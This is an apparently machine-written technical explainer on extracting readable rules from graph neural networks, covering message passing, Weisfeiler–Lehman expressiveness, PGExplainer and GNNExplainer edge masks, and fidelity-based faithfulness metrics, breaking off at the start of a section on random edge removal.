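# Recovering the rules a graph neural network has learned, using attribution and latent-space probes

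## Graph neural networks, structural rules and faithfulness

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and others apply them to road traffic, fraud detection and social networks. In graph classification, the most important task here, the network assigns a class to the whole graph, such as "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic". The network can be very accurate without anyone knowing which feature of the graph decides the class, because that information is spread over thousands of learned weights. Some researchers try to recover it as a rule that people can read, check and, in mathematics, sometimes prove.

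### One round of message passing

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its node features. For an atom these might encode the element. Where nothing tells the nodes apart, they all start with the same constant. Each layer of the network then carries out one round of message passing, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, divide into three steps:

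1. Message: for each edge, the layer computes a vector from the current vectors of the two nodes at its ends.
2. Aggregation: each node combines the messages from its neighbours into one vector, for example by adding them.
3. Update: the layer computes the node's new vector from its old one and the aggregated message.

A node's embedding is its vector after a given layer. After *k* layers, the embedding depends on everything within *k* steps of the node and nothing further away. To classify a whole graph, the network combines all the node embeddings into a single vector (pooling) and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

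A triangle and a path of three nodes can illustrate the arithmetic. In this example, every node has the feature 1 and there are no learned weights. Each message is the neighbour's number, aggregation adds the messages, the update adds the node's own number, and pooling adds the updated numbers of all the nodes.

| Graph | Sum of messages at each node | After the update | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
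| Triangle | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| Three-node path | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |

A classifier that draws its line at 8 now separates the two graphs. Had the nodes averaged their messages instead of adding them, every node in both graphs would have received 1 and ended at 2, and both graphs would have pooled to 6. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out this difference in general. A sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours' vectors, repeats included. A mean keeps only the proportions, and a maximum keeps only which values occur. Their own architecture, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), therefore adds. Its update is

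new *h*(*v*) = MLP( (1 + ε) · *h*(*v*) + sum of *h*(*u*) over the neighbours *u* of *v* ),

where MLP stands for a small ordinary neural network and ε is a number that the designer fixes or the network learns. The worked example is this formula with ε = 0 and no MLP.

### Structural rules, and why accuracy does not identify them

A structural rule is a readable condition on a graph's structure that determines its class. "Contains a triangle" is a simple one. Mathematicians have proved much more intricate ones, some of them about quivers, which are directed graphs, possibly with parallel arrows, that have no loops and no 2-cycles. An operation called mutation rewires a quiver around a chosen node, and all the quivers that can reach one another by mutation form a mutation class. He, Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, trained a GNN to sort quivers into such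 classes. For one of them, type A, Buan and Vatne had already published an exact rule in 2008. A quiver belongs to type A if and only if:

- all its cycles are oriented 3-cycles;
- no node has more than four edges;
- at a node with four edges, two belong to one 3-cycle and the other two to a different one;
- at a node with three edges, two belong to a 3-cycle and the third belongs to none.

A network can sort its training graphs correctly without following the rule a person would use. The toy network above told a triangle from a path, but its pooled number is the number of nodes plus twice the number of edges, since each edge delivers one message at each end. The network assigns a graph to the triangle class when this number exceeds 8. That rule agrees with "contains a triangle" on both training graphs, but not on a path of four nodes, which scores 4 + 6 = 10 and so lands in the triangle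 class.

The same thing can happen with thousands of graphs. In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) built a dataset called Grid-House. Each graph consists of a random part with one or two motifs (small subgraph patterns) attached. One motif is a 3×3 grid and the other is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. Graphs in the positive class contain both motifs, and graphs in the negative class contain only one. The researchers report that the random part never contains a square (a four-node cycle), while the grid contributes four and the house contributes one. The rules "has a grid and a house" and "has five squares" therefore give every graph the same label.

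There may well be a third rule, based on how many more edges than nodes a graph has. If the random part is a tree, which would explain why it has no four-node cycles, and if a single edge attaches each motif, then the edges outnumber the nodes by 1 in a graph with a house, by 3 in a graph with a grid and by 5 in a graph with both. A network could then determine the class from this difference without recognizing squares. The researchers balanced the average number of nodes between the classes so that node counts alone would not reveal the class, but this does not remove the difference between edge and node counts. Their best GIN reached a test accuracy of 1.0, but this does not show which of the three rules it learned, because the test graphs come from the same generator as the training graphs.

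We can distinguish candidate rules only on graphs where they disagree, and larger graphs often provide such cases. He et al. trained a network on quivers with 6 to 10 nodes and found that its accuracy was 99.2% on quivers with 11 nodes but 89.1% on those with 20. A network that had learned the exact rules for the classes would not have become less accurate as the quivers grew. He et al. attribute the drop to the network's four layers, which cannot capture the larger substructures of larger quivers.

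### What message passing can compute at all

The Weisfeiler–Lehman (WL) test is the standard yardstick for which rules a graph neural network can follow, as distinct from which rule it does follow. The test is an old procedure that checks whether two graphs are the same up to a relabelling of their nodes. It gives each node a starting colour, then recolours the nodes in rounds. Two nodes share a new colour only if they had the same old colour and the same collection of colours among their neighbours. If the colour counts of the two graphs ever differ, the graphs are different; otherwise, they may or may not be the same.

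Message passing works in nearly the same way, but with vectors instead of colours. A GNN layer may give the same vector to two neighbourhoods that the test distinguishes, as averaging did in the example, but it can't distinguish two that the test treats as the same. Xu and colleagues proved that if a GNN of this kind gives two graphs different embeddings, the WL test also distinguishes them. They also proved that a GNN with enough layers matches the test if its aggregation, update and pooling steps always give different outputs for different inputs, as GIN's do.

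A plain GNN without informative node features cannot compute "contains a triangle" over all graphs. For example, a ring of six nodes contains no triangle, but it gets the same output as two separate triangles when every node again has the feature 1. Each of the twelve nodes has two neighbours, so each has the value 3 after one layer, and both graphs pool to 18. More layers cannot distinguish the graphs, whatever the weights, because all twelve nodes keep receiving identical messages. Adding arrows around each cycle does not help either, because every node then has one arrow in and one arrow out.

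Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, determined how this limit applies to patterns in general. They distinguish a subgraph count, which includes every copy of the pattern, from an induced count, which excludes copies with extra edges between their nodes. A triangle contains three copies of the three-node path under the subgraph count and none under the induced count. They proved that message-passing networks cannot perform the induced count for any connected pattern of three or more nodes, but can perform the subgraph count for stars, which have one centre and any number of spokes. These results extend earlier work by Arvind and others, which showed that on graphs without node or edge features the WL test can count only stars and pairs of disjoint edges. Neither count is possible for triangles or squares.

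These results describe the worst case. Chen and colleagues point out that the WL test separates almost all pairs of different graphs, and according to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) it can distinguish most graphs in the common benchmark datasets. A plain GNN cannot compute a rule outside the limit on all graphs, but it may still agree with that rule on every graph in a particular dataset by computing something else that coincides with it there. Grid-House seems to be an example. If its nodes carry no informative features, a GIN cannot count squares in general, but one layer and a sum are enough to compare the number of edges with the number of nodes.

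A second line of theory describes the rules a GNN can express as formulas, which is closer to what someone hoping to read a rule wants. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that label single nodes true or false. Its result uses graded modal logic, whose formulas start from node colours and combine them with "not", "and" and "at least *N* neighbours satisfy ...". For instance, red ∧ ◇≥2 blue holds at a red node with at least two blue neighbours. If a node property can be expressed in first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists"), a GNN without global steps can match it on every node of every graph exactly when graded modal logic can also express it.

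One half of the proof shows how to build the network. Each coordinate of a node's vector stands for one part of the formula and is 1 if that part is true at the node and 0 if not. The function clip(*x*) raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. Summing over a node's neighbours gives the number that are blue, *s*, and clip(*s* − 1) is 1 exactly when *s* is at least 2. If *t* is that result and *r* is 1 for a red node and 0 otherwise, then clip(*r* + *t* − 1) is 1 exactly when the node is red and has at least two blue neighbours. Deeper formulas use the same construction with more layers.

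The other half rules formulas out. The intuition is that a network with *L* layers can't carry information more than *L* steps. For example, the formula "this node is red and there is a green node somewhere in the graph" is false at the first node of a chain of *L* + 2 red nodes, and becomes true if the last node is recoloured green. The network gives the first node the same label in both cases, because no message from the last node can reach it. Barceló and colleagues also saw the effect in training. On line-shaped graphs, with blue in place of green, a seven-layer network labelled only 89.2% of the nodes in its own training data correctly, when answering "false" everywhere would already have scored about 80%. A single layer with a global readout, which feeds a summary of all the nodes back to each node, labelled every node correctly.

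Global readouts let graph neural networks express more properties. Barceló and colleagues showed that networks with readouts can express everything in C2, the fragment of first-order logic with two variables and counting quantifiers, but left open whether C2 was also the upper limit. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) showed that these networks can also check whether a graph's arrows put all its nodes in a strict linear order, which C2 cannot express. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) showed that plain sums suffice for this. It also showed that if no node has more than some fixed number of neighbours, the first-order properties these networks can express are exactly those of graded modal logic plus one construction, "at least *k* nodes anywhere satisfy ...". Molecules and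 quivers of type A meet the limit on neighbours.

These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to extract a formula, with two reservations. First, the theorems concern single nodes, whereas a graph classifier adds pooling, though a sum over 0s and 1s does count how many nodes satisfy a formula. Second, and more seriously, a trained network may not compute a first-order property at all. For example, a network can decide whether a node has more red neighbours than blue by adding 1 for each red neighbour and subtracting 1 for each blue one, but no first-order formula expresses that property in general. This problem disappears if aggregation ignores repeats above a fixed number. Such networks have the same expressive power as graded modal logic, according to *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025). Ordinary sums and means are not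 bounded in this way.

### Reading a network from its input or from its hidden layers

Theory narrows down the rules a graph neural network could have learned, but it does not identify the one that a given set of weights implements. To find that rule, researchers use two kinds of post-hoc explanation, which they compute for a trained network without changing it.

One approach gives each edge or node in the input graph a score, called its attribution, for how much it matters to the prediction. PGExplainer, a method by Luo and colleagues, scores edges. When applied to a network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, it picks out the nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens.

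The other approach examines what the embeddings in the hidden layers encode. A researcher may look for groups among the embeddings or train a linear probe, a linear model that tries to predict a chosen property, such as the number of squares, from the embeddings alone. Attribution identifies a location in a single graph, so someone still has to infer a rule from many highlighted graphs. A probe tests for a property that someone has already thought of, and a good score shows that the embeddings contain this information but does not show that the classifier relies on it.

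### Faithfulness and plausibility

Either approach can produce an explanation that looks right but is wrong about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about models of text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

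On Grid-House, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the network classifies graphs by comparing the number of edges with the number of nodes. An edge in the random part then matters exactly as much as an edge in the house. An explainer that highlights the grid and the house in every positive graph will look right to anyone who knows how the dataset was made, but it describes the rule the designers intended instead of the one the network uses. A faithful explanation would shade every edge alike, which would look like a failure of the method.

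Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, because these encode what the model *should* do. Nor does a measurable benefit to users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

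Researchers are left with indirect measures of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Fidelity, the usual proxy for GNNs, has two versions. The first measures how predictions change when one removes the explanation from the graph or keeps only the explanation. The second, used for extracted rules, measures how often the rule and the network give the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the second version assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is debatable even in principle, since different procedures can produce the same outputs. In practice, researchers may not even know whether the predictions always match, because they can compare a rule with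 a network only on a sample of graphs. On the Grid-House sample, three different rules might all score 100%.

Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, than demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it will deviate from the model on some inputs, and critics can always find a counterexample. For the quiver network, faithfulness depends on the inputs. Even the mathematically correct classification agrees with the network on about 99% of the 11-node test quivers, but disagrees with it on roughly one in nine of the 20-node quivers that He and colleagues sampled.

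## How PGExplainer scores the edges of a graph

Luo and colleagues based PGExplainer, their method for scoring edges, on the idea that if a trained GNN makes nearly the same prediction from a small part of a graph as from the whole graph, that part probably contains what mattered for the prediction. Most of the algorithm is designed to make it feasible to search for such a part.

### From subgraphs to independent edges

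Luo and colleagues look for the subgraph *S* that has the greatest mutual information with the network's prediction *Y*:

MI(*Y*, *S*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *S*).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. H(*Y* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only *S*. Since H(*Y*) does not depend on the choice of subgraph, maximizing the mutual information means minimizing H(*Y* | *S*).

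A graph with *M* edges has 2^*M* candidate subgraphs, because each edge is either in or out. For a molecule with 30 bonds that is more than a billion, and the network would have to run on every one. Luo and colleagues therefore relax the problem by choosing a keep-probability θ for each edge and treating *S* as a random graph in which each edge appears independently of the others. The probability of keeping a particular set of edges is then a product with one factor per edge. This leaves only *M* numbers to find, which gradient descent can adjust in small steps.

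The independence assumption limits which explanations PGExplainer can represent. Suppose a graph contains two house motifs, each with six edges, and either one is enough for the network's prediction. The natural explanation keeps one house or the other, each with probability 0.5, but independent edges cannot represent that choice. If all twelve edges have a keep-probability of 0.5, a given house survives intact in one sample out of 64, and at least one of the two survives in about 3% of samples. The optimization therefore has to give high probabilities to the edges of one house or of both. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Luo and colleagues called the assumption quite strong, asked which kinds of graph it would suit best and worst, and later noted that the authors' rebuttal did not address the question.

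### Scoring and sampling one edge

A small neural network, the explainer, supplies the probabilities. PGExplainer first runs the GNN on the graph and collects the last-layer embedding *z* of every node. For the edge from node *i* to node *j*, it joins the two embeddings end to end and computes a score:

ω = MLP([*z*ᵢ ; *z*ⱼ]).

The score ω can be any real number. It is related to the probability θ of keeping the edge by ω = log(θ / (1 − θ)), so a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and higher scores mean the edge is more likely to stay. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, each node embedding has 20 numbers, and the explainer passes the 40 numbers from an edge's two endpoints through 64 hidden units to a single output. This takes fewer than 2,700 trainable parameters, however large the graph. To explain one node's label, the explainer also receives that node's embedding, because an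 edge can matter for one node and not for another.

To train the explainer, PGExplainer draws random masks and checks how the GNN responds. A plain yes-or-no draw for each edge would block gradient descent, since raising a keep-probability from 0.90 to 0.91 usually leaves the outcome of the draw unchanged. The method uses the binary concrete distribution instead, which produces a weight strictly between 0 and 1:

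weight = σ( (log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + ω) / τ ).

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, τ is a setting called the temperature, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a given *u*, the weight changes smoothly with the score, so the gradient exists.

For example, an edge with a keep-probability of 0.9 has a score of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197. A random draw of 0.3 adds log 0.3 − log 0.7 = −0.847, which brings the sum to 1.350. At temperature 1 the weight is σ(1.350), or about 0.79. At temperature 0.2 it is σ(6.75), or about 0.999. The table adds a lower draw and two higher temperatures.

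| Draw *u* | Sum before dividing by τ | τ = 0.2 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | −0.747 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

For this edge, the weight exceeds one half exactly when *u* exceeds 0.1, which happens in 90% of draws at any temperature. The temperature only controls how far the weight is from one half.

The last two columns matter because Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature only from 5.0 to 2.0 during training. They found that relatively high temperatures worked well, since nearly discrete masks can hinder the optimization. But at these temperatures the GNN rarely receives a subgraph whose edge weights are all close to 0 or 1. Even at 2.0, an edge with a keep-probability of 0.9 gets a weight above 0.9 in only one draw out of ten. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues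 (2020) warn that a weight that is neither 0 nor 1 may add new meaning or noise to the graph, which they call "introduced evidence". They think PGExplainer largely avoids this because its masks approximate discrete ones. The approximation is good only at low temperatures, though, and a GNN trained on molecules whose bonds are either present or absent may behave oddly when a bond has a weight of two thirds.

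### The loss and the penalties

In each training pass, PGExplainer draws one or more masks for every training graph, multiplies the messages along each edge by the edge's weight, and runs the GNN on the result. It then compares the new prediction with the original one by cross-entropy:

loss = − sum over classes *c* of P(*c* | whole graph) · log P(*c* | masked graph).

Gradient descent adjusts the explainer's parameters to reduce this loss over all the graphs together, without changing the GNN. Luo and colleagues made 30 passes over the graphs.

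*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* gives efficiency as the reason for replacing the entropy H(*Y* | *S*) with cross-entropy, but the change also corrects a flaw. Entropy is low whenever the network is confident, even if the masked graph leads it to a different class from the original prediction. Cross-entropy is lowest when the masked graph gets the same probabilities as the original graph. If the network gave a molecule a 95% probability of being mutagenic, the loss is 0.20 for a masked graph that also gets 95%, 0.69 for one that gets 50%, and 0.24 for one that gets 99%.

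Nothing so far makes the subgraph small. The complete graph reproduces the prediction perfectly, so PGExplainer adds two penalties to the loss.

The size penalty is meant to discourage keeping many edges. Luo and colleagues write it as the sum of the absolute values of the scores ω, with a coefficient of 0.05. Taken literally, this formula pushes each score toward ω = 0, where the keep-probability is one half. To shrink the subgraph, the penalty has to apply to the weights or the keep-probabilities instead.

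The entropy penalty, with a coefficient of 1.0, pushes each edge's weight towards 0 or 1. For an edge of weight *w*, the penalty is −*w* log *w* − (1 − *w*) log(1 − *w*), which equals 0.69 at a weight of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer did about as well without either penalty on all but one of their synthetic datasets.

They also propose two optional terms, which they left out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with earlier work fair. The budget term applies when the user knows roughly how large the explanation should be. With a budget of *B* edges, it is zero while the weights add up to *B* or less, and beyond that it equals the excess. The connectivity term looks at pairs of edges that share a node and penalizes them for having different weights:

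−(1 − *w*₁) log(1 − *w*₂) − *w*₁ log *w*₂.

The connectivity penalty is 0.33 for two adjacent edges with weights of 0.9, and 2.08 for an adjacent pair with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On a graph with extra random edges, this penalty turned scattered fragments of a motif into one connected piece. However, it assumes that the answer is connected, and a rule such as "has a grid and a house" involves two pieces that may lie far apart.

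After training, the edge scores are the attribution. Extracting a subgraph means taking the highest-scoring edges, and the user has to choose how many. For the pictures in their paper, Luo and colleagues took as many edges as the planted motif contained, and ten for molecules. A clear picture of a house motif therefore depends partly on knowing in advance that the motif has six edges.

### A fresh mask for every graph: GNNExplainer

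PGExplainer takes its objective from an older method, *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). GNNExplainer gives every edge of one graph its own adjustable number instead of using an explainer network. It turns these numbers into weights with a sigmoid and adjusts them by gradient descent until the masked graph yields the original prediction, again with penalties on size and entropy. It then discards the edges with low weights. For the next graph, it starts again from random values. GNNExplainer can also mask node features, which PGExplainer leaves unchanged.

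The older method runs the GNN on a single graph with the average weights, instead of sampling many random subgraphs and averaging over them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical justification for this shortcut requires a convex objective, which neural networks don't have, but say that the shortcut often led to good explanations in practice.

The shared explainer is faster than GNNExplainer because it explains a new graph in one pass, while GNNExplainer has to run a whole optimization. Luo and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 108 times, not counting the time to train the explainer.

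PGExplainer gives the same score to any two edges whose end nodes have the same embeddings, whether the edges are in the same graph or in different ones. If a graph contains two houses with identical surroundings, PGExplainer gives their matching edges the same scores, even when one house would be enough for the prediction. GNNExplainer might keep just one, depending on its random starting values. For recovering a rule, this consistency matters more than speed, because it makes the masks easier to read when comparing hundreds of highlighted graphs.

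The same consistency can hide differences in how much an edge matters from one graph to another. Suppose a network trained on the Grid-House graphs follows the rule "has a grid and a house". In a graph with both motifs, the house is essential to the prediction. In a graph with a house and no grid, the network predicts the negative class with or without the house, so the edges of the house don't matter. PGExplainer scores an edge using only the embeddings of the two nodes it connects, and these contain no information from beyond the GNN's *k* steps. If the grid is further away than that, the house gets the same scores in both graphs.

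### Gradients and edges that count against a class

Gradient methods take less compute. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes as the edge's weight moves away from 1, and one backward pass computes it for all edges. Some versions square the gradient, as Yuan and colleagues note, which removes the sign that shows whether the edge counts for or against the class. A related method, occlusion, deletes one edge at a time and records the change in the output.

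Gradients fail when the output is saturated, meaning that small changes to the input barely affect it. For example, a network might check whether a node has at least one blue neighbour by computing clip(*s*), where *s* is the number of blue neighbours and clip lowers anything above 1 to 1. If a node has three blue neighbours, all three gradients are zero. Occlusion also fails, because deleting any single edge leaves the output at 1. Mask optimization does better because it changes the edges together, and the size penalty can shrink the mask until its total weight is about that of one edge. Ying and colleagues make a similar point about cycles, where an edge may matter only because another path completes the cycle, so the contributions of single edges do not simply add up.

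Mask optimization itself follows gradients, so the two families are closer than this contrast suggests. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a network with one linear layer, the best mask under GNNExplainer's objective keeps exactly the edges with positive gradients. It also proves that in deeper networks, taking one edge at a time, the best weight for an edge is 1 if its gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient is negative throughout.

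An edge that counts against the predicted class therefore gets a weight of 0, just like an irrelevant edge. He, Rafiey and colleagues demonstrated this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. They trained a one-layer network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. When the network predicted "red", GNNExplainer kept the edges to red neighbours and dropped those to blue and grey neighbours. Its masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the positive gradients (1 means that two masks are proportional). Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target recovered the blue edges. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. The raw gradients had already separated all three kinds of edge.

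PGExplainer's loss behaves differently from GNNExplainer's on this task. GNNExplainer's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the predicted class, while PGExplainer's is the full cross-entropy with the original prediction. For example, suppose a node has three red neighbours and two blue ones, and the network computes the probability of "red" by applying a sigmoid to the red count minus the blue count. Without the penalties, the losses are as follows.

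| Edges kept | Red minus blue | Probability of "red" | GNNExplainer's loss | PGExplainer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| The three red ones | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| One red one | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

GNNExplainer's loss is lowest when the mask keeps all the red edges and removes the blue ones. PGExplainer's loss is equally low whether the mask keeps a single red edge or the whole neighbourhood, so a size penalty favours the single edge. Neither mask would lead a reader to the actual rule, which compares two counts.

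The theory fits graph classification less well than node classification. He, Rafiey and colleagues varied the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in networks of one to five layers, trained on eight real datasets. Few gradients changed sign when the networks classified nodes, but almost all did when they classified graphs, so the theorem's condition hardly ever holds for graph classification. One reason gradients can change sign is that an edge's weight applies in every layer, so even a network without nonlinear steps can depend on the square or higher powers of that weight. The gradient at weight 1 may then poorly predict the effect of removing the edge. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive gradients on these datasets too, which the researchers suggest is partly because of its penalties.

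They leave parameterized explainers such as PGExplainer to future work. PGExplainer's training signal also passes through the edge gradients, so it seems likely to show some of the same behaviour. But it gives similar scores to edges with similar embeddings, so training has to balance their gradients, which may have opposite signs in different graphs.

### The dispute over "global" explanations

Luo and colleagues say the shared explainer improves understanding as well as speed, and provides "model-level explanations for each instance with a global view of the GNN model". They argue that because the explainer fits many graphs at once, a pattern that recurs across a dataset shapes every explanation. Their supplementary experiments give this some support. As they increased the number of training instances from 1 to 30, the explanations agreed better with the planted motifs and varied less between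 runs. They acknowledge that with a single training instance, PGExplainer reduces to a single-instance method.

The NeurIPS reviewers objected to the word "global". One called the explanations of Luo and colleagues "fundamentally local" because each applies to one node or one graph. The paper's first figure presents the nitro group as the explanation for mutagens in general, but the reviewer pointed out that somebody would still have to extract this shared motif from the separate masks. Another reviewer objected to the claim that GNNExplainer can explain only single instances. Ying and colleagues had described a way to summarize a class of nodes by choosing a typical node, aligning other nodes' explanations with its explanation, and combining them into a prototype. Luo and colleagues consider this inferior because the choice of node and the alignment are not part of the optimization.

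The meta-reviewer, summing up the reviewers' discussion, asked Luo and colleagues not to describe their work as "global explanations". The version published in the proceedings still contains the phrase about model-level explanations and a global view. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues list PGExplainer among the instance-level methods, but they also say that the shared predictor can provide a global understanding of the GNN. The only method they list as model-level is XGNN, which generates new graphs that the network assigns to a chosen class with high confidence.

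The reviewers' argument is stronger. The graphs share a function that maps pairs of embeddings to scores. This function would be a global explanation if someone could read it, but it is another neural network, and its inputs are vectors with no obvious meaning. PGExplainer's output is a set of local explanations that are consistent with one another. That consistency helps someone looking for a rule, but they still have to study many masks and guess what the highlighted edges have in common.

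### What an edge mask cannot express

Some rules would be hard to guess even from perfectly faithful masks, because a mask has one number for each existing edge and nothing else.

Both explainers can weaken the edges of a graph but cannot add any, so a missing edge never receives a score. Suppose a network correctly recognizes graphs that contain no square. Deleting edges from such a graph cannot create a square, so every subgraph keeps the prediction, and the size penalty makes the empty one the best explanation. The rule for quivers of type A similarly forbids cycles other than oriented 3-cycles and nodes with more than four edges. Removing arrows can never violate either prohibition, so a mask cannot reveal whether the network uses them. The same difficulty affects molecules, and Luo and colleagues evaluated their explanations only on mutagenic ones because the others have no explicit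 motif that a mask could highlight.

Edge masks also leave every node in place. The toy network from the previous section assigns a graph to the triangle class when the number of nodes plus twice the number of edges exceeds 8. A tree with ten nodes scores 28, and it still scores 10 after a mask removes all its edges. The best edge mask is again empty because the number of nodes is enough to decide the class.

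Edge masks also fail to show counts, but in a different way. On the Grid-House graphs, a faithful mask for "has a grid and a house" would cover the 12 edges of the grid and the 6 of the house. A faithful mask for "has five squares" would leave out only the two roof edges, and this small difference disappears if the person drawing the picture decides in advance to show the top 18 edges. Even a mask of the correct 16 edges would not show whether the network requires exactly five squares, at least five, or just many edges in one region.

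Finally, a mask doesn't distinguish "and" from "or". In the mutagenicity data, both the nitro group and the amino group (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens) count as motifs for mutagens. If an explainer highlights one of each in the same molecule, the scores don't show whether the network needs both groups or whether either is enough. To find out, someone has to delete each group in turn and rerun the network each time.

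## Testing an explanation by removing edges

Deleting the highlighted edges and rerunning the network is also the usual way to score an explanation when the correct explanation is unknown. Fidelity+ measures how much the prediction changes after removing the explanation from the graph, and Fidelity− measures how much it changes after keeping only the explanation. Ideally, Fidelity+ is high because the prediction depends on the highlighted edges, and Fidelity− is low because those edges are enough to produce it.

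### Both scores on ten graphs

For a graph *G* with explanation *S*, let p be the probability that the network gives to the class of *G*. In the probability form,

Fidelity+ = average of p(*G*) − p(*G* without *S*),

Fidelity− = average of p(*G*) − p(*S* alone).

The accuracy form replaces each probability with 1 if the network predicts that class and 0 otherwise. The made-up results below are for a two-class network that classifies all ten graphs correctly, so a prediction flips when the probability of the correct class falls below 0.5.

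| Graph | Whole graph | Explanation removed | Explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

In the probability form, Fidelity+ is 0.87 − 0.51 = 0.36 and Fidelity− is 0.87 − 0.68 = 0.19. In the accuracy form, Fidelity+ is 0.5 because removing the explanation flips the predictions for graphs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. Fidelity− is 0.3 because keeping only the explanation flips the predictions for graphs 3, 6 and 8.

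The averages combine different situations. The prediction for graph 3 fails both when the explanation is removed and when only the explanation is kept. This would happen if the network required a grid and a house and the explainer had highlighted only the grid. The prediction for graph 7 holds in both tests, as it would if the graph contained two houses, either of which was enough, and the explainer had highlighted one. For graph 8, the network does well without the explanation and badly with only the explanation, so the explainer probably missed what mattered.

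Definitions also differ slightly. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) averages the absolute changes, which would raise Fidelity+ to 0.38 here because the predicted probability for graph 10 rises after the removal. It uses the true label as the class, while others use the network's own prediction, and the two differ whenever the network is wrong. Neither Fidelity+ nor Fidelity− adjusts for the explanation's size. The whole graph, used as an explanation, gets a perfect Fidelity− of 0 and usually a high Fidelity+, so scores are comparable only between explanations of similar size.

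### Fragments unlike the training graphs

Both scores assume that the network still gives sensible outputs when edges are removed. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the accepted explanation is the nitro group, which has two bonds. Keeping only those bonds leaves a fragment unlike anything in the training data. A low error rate only shows that the network is accurate on typical graphs, so its output for the fragment may be close to arbitrary. With sum pooling, for example, the fragment's embedding is the sum of three atom vectors instead of, say, twenty.

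Amara and colleagues examined how a GIN trained on MUTAG embeds such fragments. The network placed explanations taken from toxic molecules closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones, and classified these fragments as non-toxic.

Amara and colleagues also compared explainers with three reference scorings. "Truth" gives the known motif the highest scores, "Inverse" reverses those scores, and "Random" assigns scores at random. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus Fidelity−, so 1 is the best value. Truth reached only about 0.5 on every dataset with a known motif except Benzene. Inverse came first by a wide margin on MNISTbin, where the graphs come from images of digits, and Random came first on BA-2Motifs, a set of synthetic graphs that each contain either a house or a five-node cycle. Either strange inputs confused the networks or the networks never used the known motifs, and Amara and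 colleagues concede that they cannot determine which from these scores.

A flip on a strange graph can still reveal the network's rule, though. If a network sorts the Grid-House graphs by comparing edges with nodes, removing edges from the random part can change its prediction because it uses those edges. Attributing the flip to the graph's strangeness would miss that rule. Whether a flip matters also depends on which inputs the rule is supposed to cover. If the rule is about ordinary molecules, it doesn't matter that the network misjudges a loose nitro group, but it does matter if the rule is supposed to describe the network on every possible graph.

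### Removing a few edges at random

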